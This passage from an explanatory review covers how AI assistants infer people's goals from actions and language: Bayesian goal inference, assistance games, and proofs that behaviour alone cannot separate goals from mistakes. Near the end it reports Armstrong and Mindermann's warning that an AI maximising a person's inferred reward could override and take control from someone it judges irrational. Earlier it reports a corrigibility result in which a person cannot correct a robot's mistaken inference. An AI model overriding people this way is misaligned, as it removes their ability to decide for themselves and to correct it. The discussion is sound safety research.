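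Finally, for each available move, the robot averages the remaining cost over all the goals, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and takes the move with the lowest average. In one problem, there are two red doors, and the person asks the robot to unlock a red door. The robot can't tell whether the person wants the blue gem or the green one, so it unlocks the door that leads to both. The calculation assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next move. It therefore assigns no value to gathering information, and CLIPS cannot ask questions.

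The researchers wrote 30 of these puzzles and 25 problems for VirtualHome, a simulated household where the goals are tasks such as laying the table. In one household problem, the person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the robot has to infer that this means three of each. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the actions or only the instruction, with a robot that took the instruction literally, and, in the puzzles, with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

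| Method | Probability given to the true goal, puzzles | The same, household | Length of plan relative to CLIPS, puzzles | The same, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Literal reading | – | – | about 1.55 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – |

The researchers also gave the puzzles to 100 people in the United States, who assigned the true goal a probability of 0.67 on average. Nobody could score 1, because some of the puzzles don't contain enough information to determine the goal. The correlation between CLIPS's goal probabilities and people's average answers was 0.93. GPT-4V's poor result dates from 2024, so we can infer little from it about what current models can do.

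The gain from combining words with actions is large in both settings, though the researchers designed the problems to need words and actions together. The plan lengths are weaker evidence because they come from tests with a simulated person who also followed a joint plan. They do not show how well CLIPS would help someone who thinks differently.

In another puzzle, the person asks for one red key, but reaching the red gem takes two, and CLIPS fetches both. A thoughtful colleague might do the same, but CLIPS does so because it assumes that the person's plan makes sense and that the request was incomplete. If the person had wanted only one red key, CLIPS could not represent that goal, because its list of possible goals contains only gems.

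CLIPS is an approximate solution to an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant does well only if the person gets what they want, so the assistant has a reason to learn the person's goal, and the person has a reason to make it clear. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). Assistance games are usually too hard to solve exactly, and most earlier work used around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. *Provably Optimal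 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) is a theoretical paper that gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly.

### Open lists and clarifying questions

CLIPS checks every goal on its list, which becomes impractical when the list is long. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, dropped the fixed list. Like Ma and colleagues' system, their kitchen robot uses a language model to propose and revise goals, but it uses the person's actions as well as their words. It also asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the last question and then falls.

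In 967 simulated cooking sessions without questions, the robot's top guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time. A small language model working mainly from the person's stated preferences was right 56.4% of the time, but it took 13.1 unnecessary steps per session, compared with the robot's 4.9. When the robot could ask questions, it asked about two short ones per session, and its top guess was right 75% to 79% of the time. Asking questions therefore helped the robot name the right dish much more than its method of combining words with actions did. Real cooks might be less helpful than the simulated ones, who never made mistakes or changed their minds.

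Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved the Bayesian calculation into a model's training. Their model watches someone act and produces several guesses about the person's goal, with a probability q for each. Its training reward is

R = Σ qᵢ × [ln P(actions | gᵢ) + ln P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

For any given set of guesses, this is highest when each probability is proportional to likelihood times prior. The model therefore learns to give roughly the answer that Bayes' rule would give, without doing the calculation each time. The researchers still have to choose the prior. They used a uniform one in a grid world. For a household, they describe one that gives low probability to putting food in the dishwasher or laying very different numbers of plates and forks. This rules out many silly guesses, but it will also make the model slow to recognise when someone wants six plates and two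 forks for an unusual reason. After training, nobody can adjust the prior separately from the rest of the model.

Other systems have no explicit prior. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, describe a shift from Bayesian calculation to language models that reason about the person's goal in words. One such system, FISER, has a language model work out what the person is trying to do and then choose an action. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues compared FISER with a method that adds generated descriptions and pictures of each step. They used 400 household episodes and four language models, the largest of which was GPT-5, and found no significant difference between the methods. Performance depended on which language model did the reasoning and how ambiguous the request was. In the most ambiguous quarter of the episodes, the request cannot be fully resolved without strong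 assumptions about what people prefer. FISER must get these assumptions from the language model, where they are hard to inspect.

### Treating almost anything as a choice

People also reveal what they want when they correct a robot, praise it or switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives one method for interpreting all of these. The modeller first lists the options the person was choosing from, whether or not the person thought of it as a choice, and then specifies what robot behaviour each option stands for. The second step is needed because a reward function assigns values to behaviour, not to sentences or button presses. The likelihood of a choice then follows the Boltzmann rule, with the expected reward of the corresponding behaviour as the choice's value.

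| What the person does | What the person could have done instead | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route | Taken any other route | The route shown |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it any other way | The robot's route, bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Nothing | The route so far, then standing still |
| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction | Any route that fits the words, all equally likely |
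| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | What the person had expected the robot to do |

Suppose a robot is about to drive across a rug. Letting it continue is worth −2 to someone who minds about the rug and 1 to someone who doesn't, and having it stand still is worth 0 to both. With β at 1, the first person switches the robot off with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.27. From an even prior, switching it off raises the probability that the person minds to 0.77. Doing nothing lowers it to 0.14, so inaction is also evidence. Inferring this from inaction is reasonable if the person was watching and could reach the switch, but not if they were in another room, because switching the robot off was then not one of their options.

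The same method also applies to actions people take without the robot in mind. If a carpet between the door and the kitchen has no footprints on it, the people who live there have probably been walking round it, and the robot should too. To combine several kinds of evidence, the robot multiplies their likelihoods, and each kind can have its own β. A person's choice of feedback can also be evidence. Someone who switches the robot off instead of nudging its arm probably thought a small correction would not fix its plan.

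For language, the paper describes the recipe as equivalent to RSA. A robot that never moved would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have told it to. Unlike the basic RSA speaker, this person is trying to get the robot to do something valuable, like the speaker in Sumers and colleagues' game who tried to earn the listener points.

### What the models assume about the principal

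CLIPS assumes a cooperative principal who plans for both themselves and the assistant, and honestly describes part of that plan. The maze models assume a person who acts alone, which is a strong assumption when a robot is there to help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, proved that this assumption can leave the person unable to correct the robot.

In one example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other, and each builder will add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks the person is more likely to want one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side. Someone building the intended shape alone would always do this, and someone building the other shape alone would do it half the time, since the order doesn't matter. If the robot gives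 the intended shape a prior of b, the posterior is 2b / (1 + b). When b is 0.2, the posterior is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the shape is already wrong. Whenever b is below one third, no move by the person can prevent the mistake, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person is trying to signal. Someone who wanted the second shape would then have started on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. If the person is assumed to be perfectly rational, the posterior for the first shape is 1, whatever the prior was. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives the person more control. But if someone wants the second shape, is not trying to signal and happens to start at the side, the robot will be certain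 that they want the first shape and give them the wrong one.

Assistance games also assume that the principal knows the goal from the start, and even the changing-goal model assumes one definite destination at every moment. A manager who starts tidying a folder to see what is in it doesn't yet have a definite goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that develop during a conversation.

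A further assumption is that people plan well. Laidlaw and colleagues compared real Minecraft players with two models trained to maximise reward, one of them roughly Boltzmann-rational. After five minutes, the two models had built 96% and 97% of a house, while the people had built 42%. Both models also predicted people's individual moves much less accurately than models trained to imitate recordings of five players. A mixture of imitation and planning matched people's speed closely and predicted their moves almost as well as imitation alone. Other researchers have modelled people whose plans go wrong, but the simple planner is still a common starting point.

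Finally, the person's goal must be on the list. Suppose the list contains only A and B, and somebody is walking to a third place between them. Two of their first four steps favour A by 1 and the other two favour B by 1. If the interpreter starts with equal probabilities for a β of 2 and a β of 0.5, these steps leave the probabilities of A and B unchanged but raise the probability of the lower β, which represents a more careless person, to 0.83.

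## Proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

When a model of a person fits badly, the fault may lie in its list of goals or in its assumptions about how people pursue them, as with the detours in the maze experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which is wrong, even for an interpreter who already knows everything the person would ever do.

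### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the rule that turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying p to R gives a policy, π = p(R), which specifies what the person does in every possible situation.

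The interpreter in the proof already knows the whole policy π, so observing more behaviour would give it no new information. Its only task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

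A small example shows how this affects inference with Bayes' rule. A manager finds an old file and can keep or delete it. The manager wants to do one or the other, and has one of four planners.

| Planner | If the manager wants the file | If the manager wants it gone |
|---|---|---|
| Does the better thing | Keeps it | Deletes it |
| Does the worse thing | Deletes it | Keeps it |
| Always keeps | Keeps it | Keeps it |
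| Always deletes | Deletes it | Deletes it |

The manager keeps the file. Four of the eight pairs predict this, and in two of those four the manager wants the file gone. If all eight pairs have equal priors, the probability that the manager wants the file is still 0.5. If the first planner has a prior of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is 0.8. Swapping the priors of the first two planners makes it 0.2.

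The second result is about regret, meaning the value an assistant loses by not following the best policy for the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. In the file example, if keeping the file is worth −1 and deleting it is worth 1, an assistant that keeps it has a regret of 2, the largest possible. An assistant that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. Any other policy has a higher regret in its worst case. We can't infer from the theorem how bad a typical guess would be.

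### Three explanations that fit everything

Many of the planners that the first theorem allows are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three absurd pairs that fit any policy at all:

- The indifferent pair has a reward function of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The greedy pair gives 1 point for whatever the person would in fact do and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the most points. Everything the person does is exactly what they wanted.
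- The anti-greedy pair gives −1 for whatever the person would do and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the fewest points. Everything the person does is a mistake.

For a single decision, the greedy pair matches the common-sense explanation that the manager kept the file because they wanted it. The two explanations differ if the manager looks for the file in the wrong folder the next day. Most people would say that the manager wanted the file and forgot where it was. According to the greedy pair, the manager wanted to look in the wrong folder. According to the anti-greedy pair, keeping the file and looking in the wrong folder were both mistakes. All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

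The standard Boltzmann model also has a greedy pair. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour. They point out that one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule then fits anyone's behaviour perfectly, however foolish. For example, if the manager keeps nine files in ten, the rewards are ln 0.9 for keeping and ln 0.1 for deleting, and the rule turns these back into 0.9 and 0.1.

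### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

The shortest program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". A few more lines turn that into a program for any of the three absurd pairs. For the indifferent pair, those lines amount to "ignore the reward and follow this policy". So each absurd pair has a program at most a few lines longer than the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair.

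Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a pair people would accept as a fair account of somebody's goals and biases needs a much longer description, with information that is not in the policy. It would have to give the size of every bias in every situation and explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify which judgements are right where people disagree. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

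A further result holds however long the sensible pair is. Any pair (p, R) has a reversed pair (−p, −R), whose program differs by a couple of minus signs. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is the same. If the manager in the sensible pair wants to keep files and mostly succeeds, the manager in the reversed pair wants to lose them and mostly fails.

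Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is simply "0". They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short, and they say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. They call their two main propositions semi-formal. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and they support this with mostly qualitative arguments. A more formal argument would be hard to give, because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem.

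Even a small difference in length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. If the reversed pair took ten more bits, it would start out about a thousand times less likely. But this penalty would come only from the choice of programming language, and in a language designed for minimising costs, the reversed pair could be the shorter one.

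Critics have also found a gap in the argument about the sensible pair. Human behaviour is very complicated, so even a long pair could be the shortest way to generate it. If people pursue goals with imperfect planning, the shortest program for the policy may contain the sensible pair, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer. The critics add that a similar argument would count against physics, since "everything happens exactly as it did" is also a short law once the history of the universe is given.

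The criticism is partly fair. The paper gives good reasons to think that the sensible pair is long, but weaker reasons to think that it is longer than its rivals. The comparison with physics is less convincing, because the interpreter needs more than predictions. Armstrong's blog post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. Armstrong wants to work out people's preferences in order to satisfy them. All compatible pairs predict equally well, but an assistant that acted on the reversed pair would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

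Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. When Armstrong and Mindermann penalised programs that run slowly, the indifferent pair was still about as simple as the policy, and so were the other two under an extra technical assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three, but they expect that other absurd pairs would meet this requirement.

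### The comparison with Hume

In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison with Hume, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". In Bayesian terms, the interpreter needs the likelihood of a policy given a reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior over planners.

The formula shows where the extra premise comes in, but Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example suggests that this premise may not be an "ought". Alice has a very strong hand, her opponent Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her opposite goals.

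If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob, but only if the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean. A human brain has no labels. Still, telling which she was doing seems like a hard scientific problem about Alice rather than a question of what she ought to want. That kind of question arises more clearly when an assistant has to decide whether to help Alice with what she wants now or with what she would want if she thought more clearly.

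### The same reversal in speech

The reversal works for words too. The derivation that follows comes from no published paper, but it needs only one line of algebra. The RSA speaker chooses words in proportion to exp(α × U), and

exp(α × U) = exp((−α) × (−U))

The left side describes a competent speaker who wants to inform the listener. The right side describes a speaker who wants to mislead, because the utility is −U, but is systematically bad at it, because a negative α makes the best options the least likely. Both speakers have the same probability of saying any given sentence.

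In the cookie example, when Alex has eaten all four cookies, the helpful friend with α = 1 says "all" with probability 0.8. A friend who wanted the listener to guess wrong would do better to say "some", and best to say "none". But with α = −1, this misleading friend also says "all" with probability 0.8 and never says "none". The misleading friend's utterance costs are reversed as well, so this friend prefers longer utterances but tends to choose shorter ones.

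This doesn't matter to a listener who only wants to know about the cookies, because the likelihoods and the posterior are the same, but it matters to an assistant that has to act on what the speaker wants. Suppose a manager values a tidied folder at 1 and an untouched one at 0, and can write "tidy it" or "leave it" to an assistant who will obey. With α at 2, the manager writes "tidy it" with probability 0.88. A manager who values a tidied folder at −1, with α at −2, writes it with the same probability, so the assistant couldn't tell the two managers apart however many messages it read.

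RSA modellers avoid the problem by assuming that α is positive. This is surely right about nearly everyone, but we can't infer it from the words alone. Arguing that a manager whose every request backfired would notice and change their approach requires another assumption about the planner, namely that people learn in the direction of their goals.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of assumption explicit. An interpreter watches somebody who starts out choosing badly and improves. The paper assumes either that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero or that their behaviour approaches the best Boltzmann-rational policy. For each assumption, it either proves guarantees for methods of inferring the person's preferences or proves that no such guarantee is possible.

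### What more evidence can settle

More evidence can often correct a designer's mistaken prior over goals, but it can't be relied on to correct a mistaken rationality model.

Suppose the manager in the folder example gives eleven separate instructions, each favouring deletion over reorganising by two to one. The table shows the posterior for deletion under different assumptions. "Sincere" means the manager asks for what they want, and "contrary" means they talk like somebody who wants the opposite.

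| Prior for deletion | Assumed planner | After 1 instruction | After 11 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sincere | 0.67 | More than 0.99 |
| 0.01 | Sincere | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0 | Sincere | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Contrary | 0.33 | Less than 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 sincere, 0.1 contrary | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 sincere, 0.1 contrary | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The first two interpreters disagree completely after one instruction but nearly agree after eleven, because by then the evidence largely outweighs their priors. Evidence can do this only if the prior gives every possibility some probability. The third interpreter's prior gives deletion zero probability, and no number of instructions can change that.

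The first and fourth interpreters have the same prior over goals but assume different planners, so their conclusions about the manager's goal diverge further with each new instruction. Allowing for uncertainty about the planner has limited benefit. The fifth interpreter allows a 0.1 chance that the manager is contrary, so its confidence in deletion can never rise above 0.9.

In the last row, more data doesn't overcome the prior over goals either. This interpreter thinks a manager is unlikely to want deletion and equally unlikely to be contrary. When the manager keeps asking for deletion, one of the two must be true, but the interpreter can't tell which from the instructions. The probability that the manager is sincere falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and stays there. Enough data will therefore overcome a bad prior only when the interpreter already has the right planner, or at least has evidence that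 can tell the planners apart.

Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data can narrow the answer to a set of possibilities but no further. Liao and Simoni (2012), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, explain that data often outweighs the prior in ordinary problems, but that within such a set the prior still affects the answer however much data arrives. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for a more general class of models. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) considers an analyst who thinks a simplifying assumption might be true, much as the last interpreter thinks the manager might be sincere. The data may change the assumption's probability but never bring it to zero or one.

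Liao and Simoni show that an analyst can report the set itself without a prior over the possibilities in it. This is useful when the set is small. If the planner could be anything, the set contains every reward function, and reporting it would not help an assistant.

An observer can learn a lot about a person's goals from varied evidence once the planner is fixed. Somebody who always takes the stairs may like climbing or may dislike waiting for a slow lift, and watching them in a building with a fast lift would help show which. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can work out a person's rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. But the observer must assume that the person chooses by a known rule in both.

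The person's beliefs are also unknown. Rawat and Rust count 11 unknown numbers, covering rewards, beliefs and patience, in a problem with two situations and two actions, while observing behaviour gives only two. Economists often fill the gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, but sometimes they can fix the rewards instead. For example, one study assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dependence in games with a partner, where the value of an action can change with the assumptions made about planning or the partner, even if preferences stay fixed. Sharing money, for instance, looks generous unless the player expects something back, which would make it look shrewd.

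### Modelling the mistakes

In the "easy goal inference problem" described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The problem is to find any reasonable description of what the person wants. Christiano calls it easy because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still wide open.

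Christiano explains that a perfect model of someone's behaviour only allows an AI to imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so the model of mistakes determines what the AI will do differently. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this model because it rewards accurate predictions, which don't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. He suspects that writing down all the ways people fall short would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

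Christiano thinks simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

How an AI models a person's mistakes also affects whether that person stays in control. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI maximising a person's inferred reward function "would take control away from an irrational human", because it gains by overriding the person whenever it judges them irrational. They note that their model cannot yet represent a person's right to decide for themselves.

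### Regret and shared judgments

People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, that go beyond a preference for simplicity. (A related rule in philosophy, the principle of charity, is to interpret people as largely rational and right.) This agreement doesn't prove that the assumptions are correct, but it suggests that a designer could identify them and build them in.

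One candidate assumption is that people accurately report what they regret. Armstrong's post *normative assumptions regret* gives the example of someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and who says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If statements of regret are accurate, this person prefers the sword. But they might still be completely anti-rational. They could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie.

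Observing more behaviour helps at this point. If the person also goes to some trouble to get the sword, then an anti-rational account has to include the assumption that they are good at getting swords and bad at lying about them. This is more complicated than assuming that they are good at both, so a preference for simple explanations finally counts against the anti-rational account. But regret isn't always sincere, for example when somebody is thanking a formal relative for a present. A rule for when to believe people would have to be complicated, and Armstrong concedes that this removes much of the advantage.

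Armstrong regards such assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than as a way of discovering it. One reader replied that this seems to assume moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If there is already a fact about what a person wants, an assumption about regret could be true or false, like any other psychological claim.

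Another of Armstrong's posts, *Normative assumptions*, looks at how people decide what counts as a mistake. In the usual experiments on anchoring bias, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. Armstrong imagines two variations. In one, the buyer offers more after the seller compliments them and less after an insult. In the other, the same exchange is broadcast publicly. The pattern of offers could be identical in all three cases, but Armstrong would call the first a bias, the last perfectly rational and the middle one something in between.

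On this view, calling somebody irrational mostly means that they responded to something that shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks it irrational to want cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because the time of day is allowed to matter. Armstrong accepts that different people and cultures would disagree about what should matter. Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem, because their answers can also be biased or dishonest, and checking those answers means asking more people.

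### Using the structure of people's values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about how much an AI could infer. People want many things only because they lead to something else. For example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu, and an AI that understood this connection could infer one value from the other. Even without having met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, de Font-Reaulx is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions are bad for things that almost everyone values.

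The paper defines an outcome's value as its value for its own sake plus the value of its effects on other outcomes. Suppose the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, vaccination is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her.

This is useful when an AI has seen only a little of somebody's behaviour, which is always the case in practice. The greedy pair gives points for each thing the person does, so it can't predict what they will do in a new situation. A theory on which Miriam wants to stay healthy can make such predictions. But the structure doesn't rule out the reversed pair. If every basic value changes sign, so does every value that depends on it. The flu is then worth 10 and vaccination is worth −2, and the system is as coherent as before. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do for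 somebody who wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

### Asking the person

If watching someone can't settle what they want, an assistant can ask. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, study AI systems that draw on a person's diary and messages. They imagine a diarist deciding whether to join a church. The diarist would prefer to join in one possible world but not in another, and the same diary text is equally likely in both.

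Alpay and Alpay prove that any method using only the diary must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. If the method recommends joining with probability q, it is right with probability q in the first world and at most 1 − q in the second, so it can't be right more than half the time in both. More diary entries of the same kind don't change this. Alpay and Alpay describe the result as a restricted version of the obstacle Armstrong and Mindermann found.

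A reliable statement of preference, an intervention, or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible can settle the matter. Without one of these, Alpay and Alpay's ideal system would return "unresolved". They distinguish this from advising the diarist to wait, because waiting is a choice that the diarist may not prefer.

A statement of preference is also behaviour, so the speech reversal applies to it too. The assistant has to assume that the diarist is honest and knows what they want. Those assumptions can be false, but for a direct question they are much weaker than a complete theory of which of the diarist's past actions were mistakes.

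## What it costs to assume the wrong kind of rationality

An interpreter has to assume something about how people choose, and the assumption will nearly always be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. (Inverse reinforcement learning is machine learning's term for inferring a reward function from behaviour.) Designers can't wait for such an account, so they need to know which errors do serious damage.

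### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how far a person can depart from the standard models before the inference goes wrong. Their interpreter, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, is given the person's whole policy, but it also assumes a particular rule for how the person chooses. It looks for a reward function that would produce the policy under that rule.

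The inferred reward function is judged by two standards. The looser one requires only that it have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stricter one requires that it rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one does.

The Boltzmann model meets the looser standard, which requires only finding the best policies, for anyone who gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. Under the stricter standard, which requires ranking all policies correctly, it tolerates only an error in the rationality parameter β. Somebody who is careful at work and careless at home has two values of β, so a model with a single β can get the full ranking wrong while still finding the best policies. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error under either standard.

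An error in β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards. If the person's β is 1 and the interpreter assumes 2, every inferred reward is half as large as it should be, but the ranking stays the same.

The model's two other settings are the discount rate, which sets how much tomorrow's reward counts compared with today's, and the person's beliefs about what their actions will lead to. Errors in these are not harmless by either standard. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct answer, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would give one.

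The proof in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a measure of distance between two reward functions that ranges from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the assumed beliefs can make the inferred reward function about as far from the true one as an unrelated function would be.

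Suppose a detour gains someone 900 points today and loses them 1,000 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, tomorrow's loss counts as 900 today and cancels the gain. An interpreter that assumes 0.9 can therefore add this gain and loss to anybody's reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, so the detour is worth 10 points. Larger gains and losses in the same ratio make the detour worth more, and its value can outweigh everything else the person cares about.

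Beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose a person thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, right and up, or right and down. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both make the step worth 1 point on average, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where the step always goes straight, it is worth 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

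These are worst cases, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people's wants consist of enormous gains and losses that almost cancel. An interpreter could exclude such reward functions from the start, which sometimes removes the problem entirely. For example, if only one event carries any reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which policies are best. But excluding a reward function means giving it a prior of zero, and Skalse and Abate warn that the true one must not be excluded.

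### A short-sighted viewer

A wrong discount rate can also distort an ordinary inference, as a less extreme example shows. Suppose that at eleven each evening, someone either watches another episode of a series or goes to bed. The episode is worth 3 to them. Being rested the next day is worth 5, but at eleven they give tomorrow only half its weight, so going to bed counts as 2.5. With β at 1, they watch on 62% of evenings. Over eight evenings, they watch five times and go to bed three times.

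An assistant is inferring whether this viewer values being rested at 5 or at 1, and it starts with even odds. If it assumes the viewer gives tomorrow full weight, it expects someone who values rest at 5 to watch on 12% of evenings and someone who values it at 1 to watch on 88%. The viewer watched on five evenings out of eight, so under this assumption a value of 1 is more likely.

| Assumed weight on tomorrow | Assumed β | Posterior that rest is worth 5 |
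|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.02 |
| Full | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Half (correct) | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Half (correct) | 1 (correct) | 0.94 |
| Half (correct) | 2 | More than 0.99 |

In the first row, the assistant mistakes a series of late-night lapses for a considered preference. It would have done better to ignore the viewer's behaviour and keep its prior of 0.5. Lowering β to 0.25, close to the value that best fits the eight evenings, makes the error smaller. But the assistant still reaches the wrong conclusion, and it now also treats the viewer as careless.

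Skalse and Abate proved that any error in β is harmless for an interpreter with unlimited data. The last three rows show that after only eight evenings, β still has a large effect on how far the posterior moves from the prior.

The proof also requires that the interpreter can rescale the rewards to make up for a wrong β. This assistant can't, because its list of values contains only 5 and 1. If it correctly gave tomorrow half weight but assumed a β of 0.2, a value of 1 would predict watching on exactly 62% of evenings. Observing more evenings would then make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

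Suppose instead that the assistant can give rest any value. If it assumes that tomorrow counts in full and that β is 1, it will eventually settle on 2.5 for rest, which is less than the 3 for an episode, so it might reasonably start the next episode automatically. If it assumes a weight of 0.51 for tomorrow instead of the correct 0.5, it will settle on 4.9, which is nearly right. A tiny error in the discount rate does little harm here because the assistant has only one number to infer and the example has no large rewards that almost cancel.

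### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also proved a discouraging result about actions that vary continuously, like the setting of a thermostat. For any finite set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the interpreter's model predicts, but about whom the interpreter reaches a badly wrong conclusion. They think this result is unlikely to matter in practice.

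The constructed person has a strong quirk that affects only the observed actions. For example, the person might be oddly attracted to a setting of 20.137 degrees, whatever temperature they would find comfortable. This attraction covers so narrow a range that it hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the interpreter has seen only the 20.137 setting, the quirk accounts for all of its evidence.

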